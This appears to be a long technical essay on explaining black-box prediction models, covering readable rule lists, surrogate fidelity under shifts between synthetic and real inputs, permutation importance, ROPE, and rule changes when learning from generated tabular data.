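With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it found three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors but had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the same data.

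Rudin also reports that readability can improve accuracy. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and correcting them. She proposes that the law forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate readable ones are.

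### What a readable model does not solve

CORELS learned its rules from real defendants' records and outcomes. A bank that still has its loan records could train a readable model the same way and publish it. The auditor could read exactly how the bank makes its predictions without seeing a customer's file, which is better than anything a surrogate offers. A company that has lost its training data doesn't have this option. Even if the bank replaces its model, someone may still need to find out how the old one treated the people it rejected.

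Readable models may also be less accurate on harder tasks. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) agree with Rudin that readable models are preferable where possible. But they write that even the best possible single decision tree is rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, and that the more complex models that do better need explanations.

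They also describe an exception to Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong. The "born-again trees" algorithm converts a random forest or a set of boosted trees into a single tree that gives the same prediction for every possible input. It finds the smallest such tree by working through the regions into which the original model divides the input space. Because the predictions always match, fidelity is 100 percent on any distribution and can be established without customer records.

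This partly confirms Rudin's reasoning, since a bank with a readable born-again tree would have no use for the original. But the tree has to match the original model exactly, so even the smallest such tree may be too large to read. The algorithm also needs access to the model's internals, not just its answers. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given set of trees on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

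Requiring exact agreement only on plausible inputs makes the task easier. Vidal and Ferry cite work that does this when shrinking a set of trees, using a plausibility score calibrated to include a chosen share of the real data. The result is a smaller model, but deciding which inputs count as plausible requires real records.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies more philosophically that even a readable model only approximates the world, just as a surrogate approximates a black-box model. Scientists learn from idealized models that are strictly false, so people can also learn from imperfect explanations, as long as they know where those explanations are wrong.

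The comparison leaves out how each kind of error affects a rejected applicant. If the bank's readable model is wrong about borrowers, the applicant can still see the actual reason for the rejection and dispute it, whereas a wrong surrogate gives them a reason the bank never used. The proviso is also hard for the auditor to meet, because the auditor can use queries to find where the surrogate and the model disagree, but not how many real applicants those disagreements affect.

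### What happens when features are shuffled

The objection to artificial inputs is clearest in work on permutation importance, a common way to measure how much a model relies on a feature. An analyst shuffles that feature's values among the real cases, leaves everything else alone and records how much worse the predictions become:

importance of feature *j* = average error after shuffling *j* − average error before

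Shuffling a feature's values breaks its connection to the other features, so it creates combinations that may never occur. Hooker and Mentch, in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), argue that the results can be highly misleading because the model has to extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data.

Suppose income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1, are almost equal for every customer, and the amount a customer repays depends only on income. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Both features predict repayment almost equally well, so suppose half the trees use only income and half use only savings. A customer with 0.9 on both gets a prediction of 0.9 from every tree.

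Shuffling savings then gives this customer savings of 0.1, while income stays at 0.9. The income trees still predict 0.9, but the savings trees predict 0.1, so the forest's average drops to 0.5. The error rises sharply, and savings appear important even though they have no effect on repayment.

Hooker and Mentch ran a similar experiment with two correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. In regions without data, some trees relied on the relevant feature and others on the irrelevant one, which inflated the irrelevant feature's importance. They also trained 100 neural networks on the same kind of data, and the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. This variation can also inflate a feature's importance.

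Their main simulation used ten features, and the outcome was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They generated ten datasets of 200 cases with independent features, and ten more in which the first two features had a correlation of 0.9. The weights stayed the same, but in random forests the correlation raised the permutation importance of both features. A linear regression doesn't have this problem because it extends the same straight-line relationship into regions without data, and in this simulation that relationship was the true one.

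Hooker and Mentch compared four alternatives:

- drawing new values for the feature from those that occur alongside the case's other features
- removing the feature and training a new model
- shuffling the feature and training a new model
- drawing new values as in the first method and then training a new model

The four methods ranked the features in much the same order, and all lowered the importance of the two correlated features. None recovered the original weights. The formula that Hooker and Mentch prove for linear models implies that a correlation of 0.9 would reduce each correlated feature's importance by about four-fifths, because each can largely substitute for the other and losing one does little harm. A correlated feature with a weight of 1 would then rank slightly below the independent feature with a weight of 0.5.

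The choice of method also changed the results on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under the standard permutation measure but quite unimportant when they shuffled its values and retrained the model. An analyst using the standard measure to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

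All four alternatives need real data. Three of them also describe newly trained models, whereas the auditor wants to know about the one the bank uses. But Hooker and Mentch do not object to surrogates. One method they recommend is fitting a simple additive model, in which each feature contributes separately, to the black-box model's predictions.

They also exempt LIME from their criticism because it examines the model close to a real case. The earlier example of age and credit history suggests this exemption is too generous, because some of the applicant's closest neighbours were impossible.

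*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to SHAP and several other measures. Rudin is a co-author, but the paper aims to repair these measures rather than abandon them. One of its methods converts each feature to a bell-shaped scale, predicts it from all the other features, shuffles only the part the prediction misses, and converts the results back to the original scale.

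When two features had a correlation of 0.95, ordinary shuffling produced points far from the data, while this method kept them within it. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new points follow the real distribution if the features fit a Gaussian copula, which models features that tend to rise and fall together. A Gaussian copula can't represent a strict limit, such as the limit that age sets on the length of a credit history, so the method could still produce some impossible applicants. The method also needs real records to learn the relationships among features.

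### Extrapolation is also part of the model

Defenders of unrestricted queries can reply that the forest in the savings example does use savings, since half of its trees use nothing else. Shuffling reveals this, and the result would mislead only someone who took it as a fact about repayment.

Borgonovo and colleagues provide the mathematics for this reply. They consider the index

τ = ½ E[(*f*(*x*′ⱼ, *x*₋ⱼ) − *f*(*x*))²]

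where *x*′ⱼ is a new value for feature *j* and *x*₋ⱼ stands for the other features, which do not change. If the new value can be any that the feature takes in the data, the index is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the feature. If it must be one that occurs alongside the other features, the index can be zero for a feature the model relies on heavily. For example, if savings always equalled income exactly, there would be no other realistic value to try. Both features would score zero, even if the model used nothing else.

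An auditor who suspects that a model uses postcode should therefore be willing to try unlikely combinations. Some of these combinations occur in practice because people make mistakes on forms. Rudin complains that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS scores. If each of 130 answers on a form had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one error.

Unrestricted queries can reliably show that the bank's model uses a feature, but they are a poor guide to how much that feature matters for real applicants. The 100 neural networks disagreed most where they had no data, so the next retraining might greatly change how the bank's model responds to unlikely applicants, with little change for ordinary ones.

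### Knowledge that is not in the data

Even with every real record, an auditor would not know which rules make sense. The records may show that two features are related without showing whether one causes the other. Rudin argues that what makes a model readable depends on the field, so people who know the field have to help define the model's features and constraints. For instance, a lender might require that more late payments never reduce the predicted risk.

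In her medical example, Zech and colleagues found that a neural network was using the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine and not anything inside the patient. The network had learned this shortcut from real images. A faithful surrogate would have reproduced it, and held-out images from the same source might not have exposed it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model can predict outcomes correctly, and an explanation can correctly identify what the model relies on, even if the model does not reach those outcomes the way the phenomenon does.

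Supporters of surrogates can answer that a doctor would immediately object to a rule containing the word "portable" but could learn nothing from a list of the network's weights. Rudin concedes this point, writing that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem. LIME's explanations similarly showed that a classifier of newsgroup posts relied on words from message headers.

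Expert knowledge can also replace some of the missing data. An auditor can recognize an impossible credit history without customer records, and can discard applicants who have one before querying the model. Vidal and Ferry describe algorithms that follow rules of this kind, including rules about which features a person can change, while searching for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction. But these rules don't show how common each kind of possible applicant is, and a wrong mix of ages was enough to mislead the auditor who queried the model uniformly.

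An expert's approval of an explanation is weaker evidence than an expert's objection. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), critics cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. A doctor who finds a rule sensible has judged the rule, not whether the model follows it. The doctor can also judge only the rules the explanation includes. If a hospital's generator produced X-rays without the word "portable", a surrogate fitted to those images would contain no rule about that word for the doctor to object to.

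## On which inputs must an explanation agree with the model?

A surrogate with no rule about the word "portable" can agree with the hospital's model on every generated X-ray but disagree with it on many real ones. Fidelity, the surrogate's agreement with the model, is always relative to some distribution of inputs, so changing the distribution can change both a surrogate's score and which surrogate scores best.

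### How far fidelity can move

Let *A* be the set of inputs on which the surrogate *g* and the black-box model *f* agree. Fidelity on real cases is the probability that P gives to this set, and fidelity on synthetic queries is the probability that Q gives to it:

F(*g*, P) = P(*A*) and F(*g*, Q) = Q(*A*)

The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single set of inputs. Since *A* is one such set,

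|F(*g*, P) − F(*g*, Q)| ≤ TV

If the distance between P and Q is 0.1 and a surrogate has a fidelity of 95 percent on the queries, its fidelity on real cases is at least 85 percent. This holds for any model and any surrogate. We can't guarantee a higher minimum without knowing where the surrogate and the model disagree, because they might disagree where P and Q differ most.

The auditor also uses the queries to choose a surrogate, which can double the loss. Let *g*₁ be the allowed surrogate with the highest fidelity on Q, and *g*₂ the one with the highest fidelity on P. Then

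F(*g*₁, P) ≥ F(*g*₁, Q) − TV ≥ F(*g*₂, Q) − TV ≥ F(*g*₂, P) − 2TV

The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle step holds because *g*₁ is the best surrogate on Q. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound for classifiers trained on one population and used on another, which includes the same term, twice the total variation distance. It also includes a term for sampling error, which more queries reduce, and a term for any change in the labelling rule, which is zero here because the same model labels both kinds of input.

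In practice the distance is often too large for the bound to help. For example, the distance would be 1, its maximum, if every synthetic row and no real row had a fractional education code like those in the artificial census data described earlier. The bound would then allow any difference in fidelity, even for a tree that the fractions barely affect.

A narrower measure uses only sets of inputs on which two surrogates of the allowed kind could disagree, so it leaves out differences too fine for a small tree to express. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates this distance for explanations that translate a network's internal activations into concepts a person can read. The researchers learn the translation from an auxiliary dataset, then train a classifier to tell auxiliary cases from target ones. Their estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's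 error rate, so it is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is never wrong. The estimate's correlation with the translation's actual error on the target data was above 0.9. This makes it a much more useful guide than the total variation bound, but computing it requires cases from the target distribution, which the auditor doesn't have.

### Why small surrogates suffer most

Suppose a model takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs yes below 0.05, no from 0.05 up to 0.5, and yes from 0.5 upwards. The auditor draws queries uniformly and allows the surrogate a single threshold. The best such rule is "yes from 0.5", which disagrees with the model only below 0.05, so its fidelity is 95 percent.

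Now suppose that 90 percent of real cases lie evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the rest lie evenly between 0.1 and 1. Half of the first group, or 45 percent of all cases, falls below 0.05, so the auditor's rule has a fidelity of 55 percent. The rule "yes below 0.05" has a fidelity of 94.4 percent, because it is wrong only from 0.5 upwards, where 5.6 percent of real cases lie.

| Surrogate | Fidelity on uniform queries | Fidelity on real cases |
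|---|---|---|
| Yes from 0.5 | 95% | 55% |
| Yes below 0.05 | 50% | 94.4% |
| Yes below 0.05 and from 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The total variation distance here is 0.8, because 90 percent of real cases but only 10 percent of queries lie below 0.1. The bound therefore allows a difference of up to 80 percentage points, about twice the difference for either one-threshold rule.

With two thresholds, the surrogate matches the model everywhere, so the auditor no longer has to choose which region to get right. The narrower distance also comes with a bound on error, which includes an extra term for this conflict. That term is the lowest sum of the error rates on P and Q that any allowed surrogate can achieve. It is zero with two thresholds and 0.5 with one, where the best rule is "yes from 0.5", which is wrong on 5 percent of queries and 45 percent of real cases.

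More capacity helps only on the parts of the input space that the queries cover. If the auditor had drawn numbers only from 0.1 upwards, "yes from 0.5" would have matched every query, and the auditor would have had no reason to add a second threshold. The capacity needed also grows quickly with the number of features. A model that needs two thresholds on each of ten features can divide the input space into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, regions, and a tree that had to match it everywhere might need a leaf for each.

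A surrogate can be kept small by having it cover less. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning the size of the region it describes. They fitted logistic regressions to a neural network's predictions in circles of different sizes around one case. Fidelity generally rose as the circle shrank, but the explanation also changed. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle and negative in smaller ones. An applicant in that position would be told that the feature counted for or against them depending on how widely the explainer had sampled.

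Poyiadzi and colleagues refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius, each time on a fresh draw of 200 points. One coefficient still moved from negative to positive as the circle grew, so sampling noise does not explain the reversal.

Even within a fixed region, the distribution of sampled inputs affects the explanation. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) describes a test with 50 cases from an artificial two-feature dataset. The researchers sampled points from a small square around each case, first uniformly and then from distributions increasingly close to the true one. As the samples became more realistic, the surrogates became more like those fitted to the true data.

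A similar effect appears in explainers for language models that describe activations with a limited set of learned directions. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a bound on how far the best set of *r* directions can move when the inputs change:

‖Π′ − Π‖ ≤ (2/γ) · ‖*M*′ − *M*‖

Here *M* records how strongly activations vary in each direction, Π represents the *r* directions in which they vary most, and the primes mark the new inputs. The gap γ is the difference in strength between the last direction included and the first left out. When γ is small, even a slight change in the inputs may swap those two directions. An explainer that could represent both would not need to leave either out, much as a second threshold resolved the earlier example.

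Marton and colleagues explain their results by the surrogate's capacity, arguing that realistic queries matter most for simple surrogates because a complex one is less likely to neglect a region that turns out to be important. On real cases, their soft trees did average ten points more than ordinary trees with uniform queries, but they averaged eight points less with normal queries.

An earlier version of their study also included soft trees that test one feature at a time. These should be able to express much the same rules as ordinary trees, but with uniform queries they averaged 51.0 percent, against 72.8 percent for ordinary trees. On several datasets the soft trees' scores were the same in every trial, which again suggests constant predictions. So some of the differences that Marton and colleagues attribute to capacity may come from how well each kind of tree trained.

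### A tree that predicted default for almost everyone

The two-feature demonstration by Marton and colleagues shows how fitting a small tree to artificial queries can produce a poor explanation of a network. Many of the network's training cases lay in the bottom left corner of the plot, where it predicted one class in a small area. Few or none lay in the top right. Trees fitted to artificial queries reproduced the large areas but missed the small one, so none matched the network on more than 36.2 percent of its data, which is worse than random guessing between two classes. An ordinary tree fitted to the training data matched the network closely, so the queries caused the mismatch, not the type of surrogate.

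Their case study of credit-card default shows the same thing in real data. The dataset covers 30,000 clients in Taiwan and has 23 features, including age, education, credit limit, and six months of bills, payments and delays. Marton and colleagues trained a network to predict default, then fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions for artificial clients, which came from the generator they also use for Interpretation Nets. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7 percent of the artificial clients but on 25.3 percent of the real ones.

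The tree first tests whether a client paid more than 373,000 in a particular month. Marton and colleagues give the month as six months ago in their case study but as last month in their introduction. The dataset has a separate column for each. UCI, the university repository that hosts the dataset, documents them as the payments for April 2005 (six months ago) and September 2005 (last month), both in New Taiwan dollars. This description follows the case study because it gives the fuller account.

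The tree sends every client who paid more than 373,000 into the right branch, where it always predicts no default. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients fall into that branch, and all six end up in the same leaf, so the branch's remaining tests don't separate any real clients. An auditor reading the tree might still conclude that one large past payment outweighs everything else in a client's history. Another 29,928 clients land in the far-left leaf, which predicts default, and the tree predicts no default for only 7 clients in total.

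The rule about large payments is correct for the six people it covers, none of whom defaulted. The errors are on the other side of the split. Because the tree predicts default for practically everyone, its fidelity of 25.3 percent is roughly the share of clients for whom the network predicts default. An auditor who trusted the tree would report that the network predicts default for nearly all of the bank's clients, when it does so for about a quarter.

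The tree learned from artificial clients probably failed on real ones because of how Marton and colleagues scale the data. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, so a few enormous payments leave almost all real clients near 0. The artificial values are spread much more evenly, so a split at 373,000 can divide them usefully. Apart from sampling error, the fall of 57.4 points also means that the total variation distance between artificial and real clients was at least 0.574.

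The tree in the case study was unusually bad. Over ten trials with the same kind of queries, fidelity on real clients averaged 69.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Even that average is below the roughly 74.7 percent fidelity of predicting repayment for everybody. An auditor who fits one tree might get a much better one, but they couldn't know that from a high score on the queries.

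### Typical applicants and unusual ones

Marton and colleagues conclude that an explanation should match the model where there are many real cases, and are less interested in how the model treats inputs that never occur. This seems right for a bank's customers, or for a doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic model. A surrogate has a limited number of splits, so using some on inputs that never occur leaves fewer for real people. NeuroRule's loss of accuracy with random inputs also supports this view.

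However, a surrogate can match most real cases and still fail a particular group. If a group makes up 5 percent of applicants, a surrogate can mispredict the model's output for all of them and still have 95 percent fidelity on P. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) examines how well additive models and shallow trees imitate black-box models for different subgroups, and reports fidelity gaps of up to 13.5 percent. Gaps remained when the researchers trained the black-box models on equal numbers of cases from each subgroup.

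Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a larger difference in data on Californian housing. He trained a network on homes in the middle 80 percent of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. He measured the fit by *R*², which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the network's output exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the network's average. *R*² was about 0.65 in the middle of the range and 0.289 in the lowest tenth. Part of this drop may come from the measure, because the same error lowers *R*² more in a group where the network's predictions vary little. In the highest tenth, which the network had not trained on either, *R*² was again about 0.65, so unfamiliar cases don't always reduce fidelity.

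An auditor may also have good reason to care about cases that are absent from the records. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) points out that many of the faults people hope to find by using explanations appear only when the population changes. In a well-known example, a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Those patients had received more intensive care, so the pattern would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needs such care.

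They also give a simple case in which perfect fidelity is misleading. Two features always have the same value in the data. The model uses only one of them, and the surrogate uses only the other. The model and surrogate agree on every recorded case, so no test on P can reveal that the surrogate uses the wrong feature. If the features became independent, with each equally likely to be above or below the model's threshold, agreement would drop to 50 percent.

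Broad sampling is better for an auditor looking for this kind of fault. Suppose a model behaves badly in a region that takes up 1 percent of the input space but contains only one in 100,000 real applicants. Ten thousand applications drawn from P would have about a 10 percent chance of including any from that region, while ten thousand uniform queries would include about a hundred. Missing the region would matter if the bank were about to enter a market where such applicants are common.

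Uniform queries do not predict what next year's applicants will look like, though. Most of the combinations they produce may be no more likely in a recession or a new country than they are now. An auditor worried about new cases needs to specify which changes are plausible.

Averaging cannot satisfy both of the auditor's needs either. In the threshold example, on an equal mix of uniform queries and real cases, "yes from 0.5" would have an average fidelity of 75 percent and "yes below 0.05" would have 72.2 percent. The auditor would choose the first rule, which matches the model on only 55 percent of real cases. Reporting each fidelity separately is more informative, as is fitting one surrogate for typical applicants and another for unusual ones.

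### Weighting the queries

If the auditor knew how common each kind of applicant was, uniform queries could still produce an explanation for real cases. Importance weighting gives each query *x* the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *p* and *q* are the densities of P and Q. Averaged over queries from Q, the weighted agreement equals fidelity on P. In the threshold example, a query below 0.1 has a weight of 9 and any other query has a weight of 1/9. The rule "yes from 0.5" agrees with the model on the 5 percent of queries between 0.05 and 0.1, which contribute 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, and on the 90 percent above 0.1, which contribute 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. The total is 55 percent, the rule's fidelity on real cases, although every query came from the uniform distribution.

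For this kind of correction, Mohri assumes in *Advanced Machine Learning* that the labelling rule is the same in both distributions, which is true when one model labels everything. The formula for the weights also requires *q* to be above zero wherever real applicants occur, because weighting can't correct for applicants who never appear among the queries.

Weighting also wastes queries, because the estimate depends mostly on the few with large weights. A standard approximation divides the number of queries by the average squared weight. That average is about 8.1 in the example, so a million weighted queries are about as informative as 123,000 real cases. If ten independent features all had the same mismatch, the divisor would be 8.1 to the tenth power, or more than a billion, and a million queries would be less informative than one real case.

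The auditor's larger problem is that *p* is unknown. The bank could help without releasing individual records, for example by publishing the share of applicants in each age band. In the earlier example, where uniform queries included too many people over 50, those shares would have been enough to pick the better rule. They would not correct mismatches in features the bank did not report, or in how features combine.

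### Explanations built to survive a shift

Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that weighting doesn't suit their problem, because it needs data from the new population and nobody may know in advance which population that will be. Their method, ROPE, looks for an explanation that does as well as possible under the worst of many shifts. It tries to minimize

max over δ in Δ of E[ℓ(*g*(*x* + δ), *f*(*x* + δ))]

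where ℓ measures disagreement, the average is over recorded cases *x*, and δ is a change applied to all of them at once. The set Δ limits the size of the change to any one feature and the total change across features. It therefore includes the changes people usually ask about, in which one or two features differ and the rest stay the same.

Because the worst shared shift is hard to compute, ROPE finds the worst change for each case separately, which can only make the test stricter. For a linear surrogate, it repeatedly estimates the change that would cause the most disagreement and adjusts the coefficients to reduce that disagreement. For a rule set, it tries a sample of changes to each case and counts a rule as wrong if any change makes the model's prediction differ from the rule's.

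Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst-case error is at most ε, then changing one feature by a permitted amount changes the surrogate's and the model's outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. This rules out the earlier failure with two identical features, provided the permitted changes are large enough to alter the model's prediction. If a surrogate used the wrong feature, changing that feature would change the surrogate's output but not the model's.

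The researchers tested ROPE on about 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each dataset contained people from two places, such as two states. They built the explanations with records from one place and measured fidelity to a neural network in both. The table gives fidelity for the place where the explanations were built, then for the other place. MUSE is an earlier method that produces rule sets for a whole model. The last two rows use a separate ROPE surrogate for each of several groups of similar people.

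| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.76 |
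| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

ROPE's explanations lost 0 to 7 percent of their original fidelity, while those from the other methods lost 12 to 23 percent. A small loss doesn't make an explanation faithful if its fidelity was low to begin with. For example, ROPE's single logistic regression lost only 3 percent on the bail data but was still less faithful than LIME or SHAP in the second state. The ROPE versions with several surrogates were the most faithful in the second location on all three datasets, and the version with several rule sets beat the best older method by 9 to 12 points.

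The surrogate's limited capacity explains much of this pattern. In the threshold example, the best one-threshold rule across the two distributions is "yes from 0.5", and its worst-case score is only 55 percent. Guarding against shifts can't help a surrogate that is too simple to match the model on both distributions, but adding surrogates for different groups can.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the auditor's situation. They trained a readable logistic regression on bail records from one state, treated it as a black-box model, and explained it using only records from the other state. The distance between the true coefficients and those in the explanation was 2.69 for ROPE's single logistic regression, compared with 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. When the hidden model was a rule set, ROPE's single rule set recovered an average of 6.23 of the model's rules, compared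 with 4.39 for MUSE. An explanation built from the wrong population can therefore recover more of a model's logic if its makers prepare for the mismatch.

The substitutes in that experiment were real defendants, who presumably resembled those in the first state in most respects. Starting ROPE from artificial clients like those in the credit-card study would be much riskier. ROPE permits only small changes to a few features, and these might never make artificial clients spread across the whole scale resemble the real ones concentrated at the bottom.

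## Do better samples give better explanations?

ROPE is designed to make an explanation robust to differences between its inputs and real ones. The bank could instead reduce those differences by training a better generator. A short proof supports people who think realistic samples are enough and so expect a better generator to give a better explanation, but the connection is much looser in experiments.

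Most of the evidence comes from the generated-label setting, where the generator can misrepresent both the borrowers' characteristics and which of them default.

### Why the answer should be yes

Suppose the auditor will accept only rule sets of a certain size. Let R_P(*g*) be the average loss of a rule set *g* on real data, where the loss might be the error rate, and let R_Q(*g*) be its average loss on synthetic data. Yang et al. define the discrepancy between the two distributions as the largest gap between these losses for any allowed rule set:

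D = max over *g* of |R_P(*g*) − R_Q(*g*)|

Let *g*_P be the allowed rule set with the lowest loss on real data, and *g*_Q the one with the lowest loss on synthetic data. Three steps limit how badly *g*_Q can do on real data:

1. R_P(*g*_Q) ≤ R_Q(*g*_Q) + D
2. R_Q(*g*_Q) + D ≤ R_Q(*g*_P) + D
3. R_Q(*g*_P) + D ≤ R_P(*g*_P) + 2D

The first and third steps use the definition of D, and the second holds because no allowed rule set has a lower error rate than *g*_Q on synthetic data. If the best rules for real borrowers are wrong 20 percent of the time and D is 3 percentage points, the best rules for synthetic borrowers are wrong about at most 26 percent of real borrowers. A generator that lowers D also lowers this limit.

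The earlier bound used total variation distance and had the same factor of two. But if losses lie between 0 and 1, D is never larger than that distance and can be far smaller. For example, the fractional education codes add nothing to D if the rules can split only halfway between whole numbers and each code has moved by less than half a step.

### What the bound leaves open

A small discrepancy guarantees similar errors but not similar rules. Suppose the auditor has to choose between two invented rules for predicting default:

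| Rule | Error on real borrowers | Error on synthetic borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on late payments | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| Based on postcode | 20.3% | 20.1% |

The discrepancy is only 0.4 percentage points, and the auditor who learns from synthetic borrowers loses 0.3 points of accuracy on real ones. But the auditor would give the wrong explanation, reporting that postcode predicts default best when late payments are the better predictor.

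Calculating D also requires real cases with known outcomes, because one of the two losses in its definition is measured on real data. Testing one rule set on both real and synthetic data gives only a lower bound on D, since another rule set might show a larger difference.

The bound can show that D is large, but not that it is small. If the best rules for synthetic borrowers do much worse on real borrowers than the best real rules, D must be at least half the difference. If both sets of rules do equally well on real borrowers, D may still be large, because the only rule sets that perform differently on the two distributions might be ones that neither learner would choose.

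### Retraining real rules on synthetic data

Yang et al. tested how much rules change in practice. Each of their rule models starts from a base value and adds or subtracts a weight for every rule that a case satisfies. They allowed at most 20 rules, because people struggle to read and compare more than that. They also required the rules learned from real data to reach 85 percent accuracy on held-out real data, so that a poor fit alone would not explain a change in the rules.

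They first learned a rule set from real data. Then they gave it to the learner as a starting point, continued training on synthetic data and compared the result with the original. They did this for six public tables, including Adult (the census incomes), California Housing and German credit, with five generators. CTGAN and TVAE are neural networks designed for tables. The other three use language models:

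- GReaT writes each row as a sentence, such as "Latitude is 37.88", and continues the text.
- HARMONIC shows a language model five real rows and asks for a similar one.
- RealTabFormer appears in the results as "Real". Yang et al. once describe this entry as training on the original data, but their figures treat it as RealTabFormer's output.

They compared the two rule sets with four measures, three of which are defined here. The *transfer gap* is the retrained rules' loss on real test data minus the original rules' loss on the same data. *Support shift* is how much more or less often each original rule applies in the synthetic data. *Rule overlap* is the number of rules the two sets share divided by the number of distinct rules across both sets. Two rules count as the same if they cover almost the same cases.

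The fourth measure is orthogonal gradient energy, or *drift*. To calculate it, they apply the original rules to the synthetic rows and work out how each prediction should move to reduce the loss. Changing a rule's weight moves the predictions for all the rows it covers by the same amount, so if one of those predictions should rise and another should fall, no new weight for that rule can fix both. Drift measures the part of the required movement that no change of weights can produce, so a high value means that fitting the synthetic data requires new rules.

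| Generator | Adult: transfer gap | Adult: drift | Adult: overlap | California: transfer gap | California: drift | California: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONIC | −0.051 | 4.337 | 0.152 | 0.765 | 52.43 | 0.053 |
| GReaT | −0.008 | 11.90 | 0.462 | 0.354 | 222.8 | 0.290 |
| RealTabFormer | −0.024 | 2.550 | 0.250 | 0.041 | 38.42 | 0.600 |
| TVAE | −0.017 | 14.13 | 0.600 | 0.183 | 276.7 | 0.176 |
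| CTGAN | −0.031 | 2.260 | 0.143 | 1.080 | 55.56 | 0.250 |

On Adult, GReaT had the transfer gap closest to zero, but its drift was more than five times CTGAN's. Someone who checked only how well the retrained rules predicted real incomes would have seen nothing wrong with GReaT's data. This is the clearest sign in the study that a predictive test can miss a change in the explanation.

All five gaps on Adult are negative, however, so the retrained rules predicted real incomes slightly better than the original ones. The gap in the proof cannot be negative, because it is measured against the best possible rules for real data. The learner evidently had not found those rules at first, and a second round of training helped. GReaT's gap is closest to zero because its data helped the least.

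The other two Adult columns are harder to reconcile. More drift should mean more new rules and less overlap, but TVAE had the highest drift and the highest overlap, and CTGAN had the lowest of both. The drift values are also puzzlingly large, because the published definition divides by the number of synthetic rows, which would keep drift below 1 for a yes-or-no outcome such as a high income. If the calculation left out that division, larger synthetic tables would tend to get higher values, and drift could be compared only between tables of equal size.

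### Fifteen rules that survived

The result seems much clearer on California Housing, where the task is to predict a district's median house value. Each set has 20 rules, so RealTabFormer's overlap of 0.600 means that the two sets share 15 rules, while HARMONIC's 0.053 means that they share two.

RealTabFormer's 15 rules almost certainly survived from the set the learner started with. In the published lists, all 15 have exactly the same conditions as the original rules, down to the last decimal place. One requires a median income of at least 6.184 (in tens of thousands of dollars) and at least 3.8044 rooms per home. A learner that started from nothing would be very unlikely to find the same thresholds for all 15 rules in generated data.

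Rule overlap in this study therefore counts the real rules that remained after the synthetic data was introduced. An auditor who has only a synthetic table cannot start from the real rules and might find far fewer of them. The experiment suits a bank checking its generator before releasing the output, because the bank can learn the original rules. It is weaker evidence of what a recipient would learn.

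HARMONIC's data did displace the original rules, and Yang et al. trace one consequence. Three of the original rules raise the predicted value of homes in southern California. In an invented district at latitude 33.6 in greater Los Angeles, with older homes, moderate incomes and few people per household, all three rules apply and together add about $114,000. HARMONIC's data instead produced a rule under which southern latitude lowers the predicted value, subtracting about $25,000 from many southern districts with between 550 and 2,158 residents.

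The reversal is less complete than those two results suggest. The original rules also include a penalty of about $32,000 for newer homes in the southeast of the state. Some of HARMONIC's rules add value in the south, though they also cover much of the north. A map of total predictions is better evidence than any single rule, and on Yang et al.'s map, HARMONIC's rules mostly gave lower values south of latitude 34 than the original rules did.

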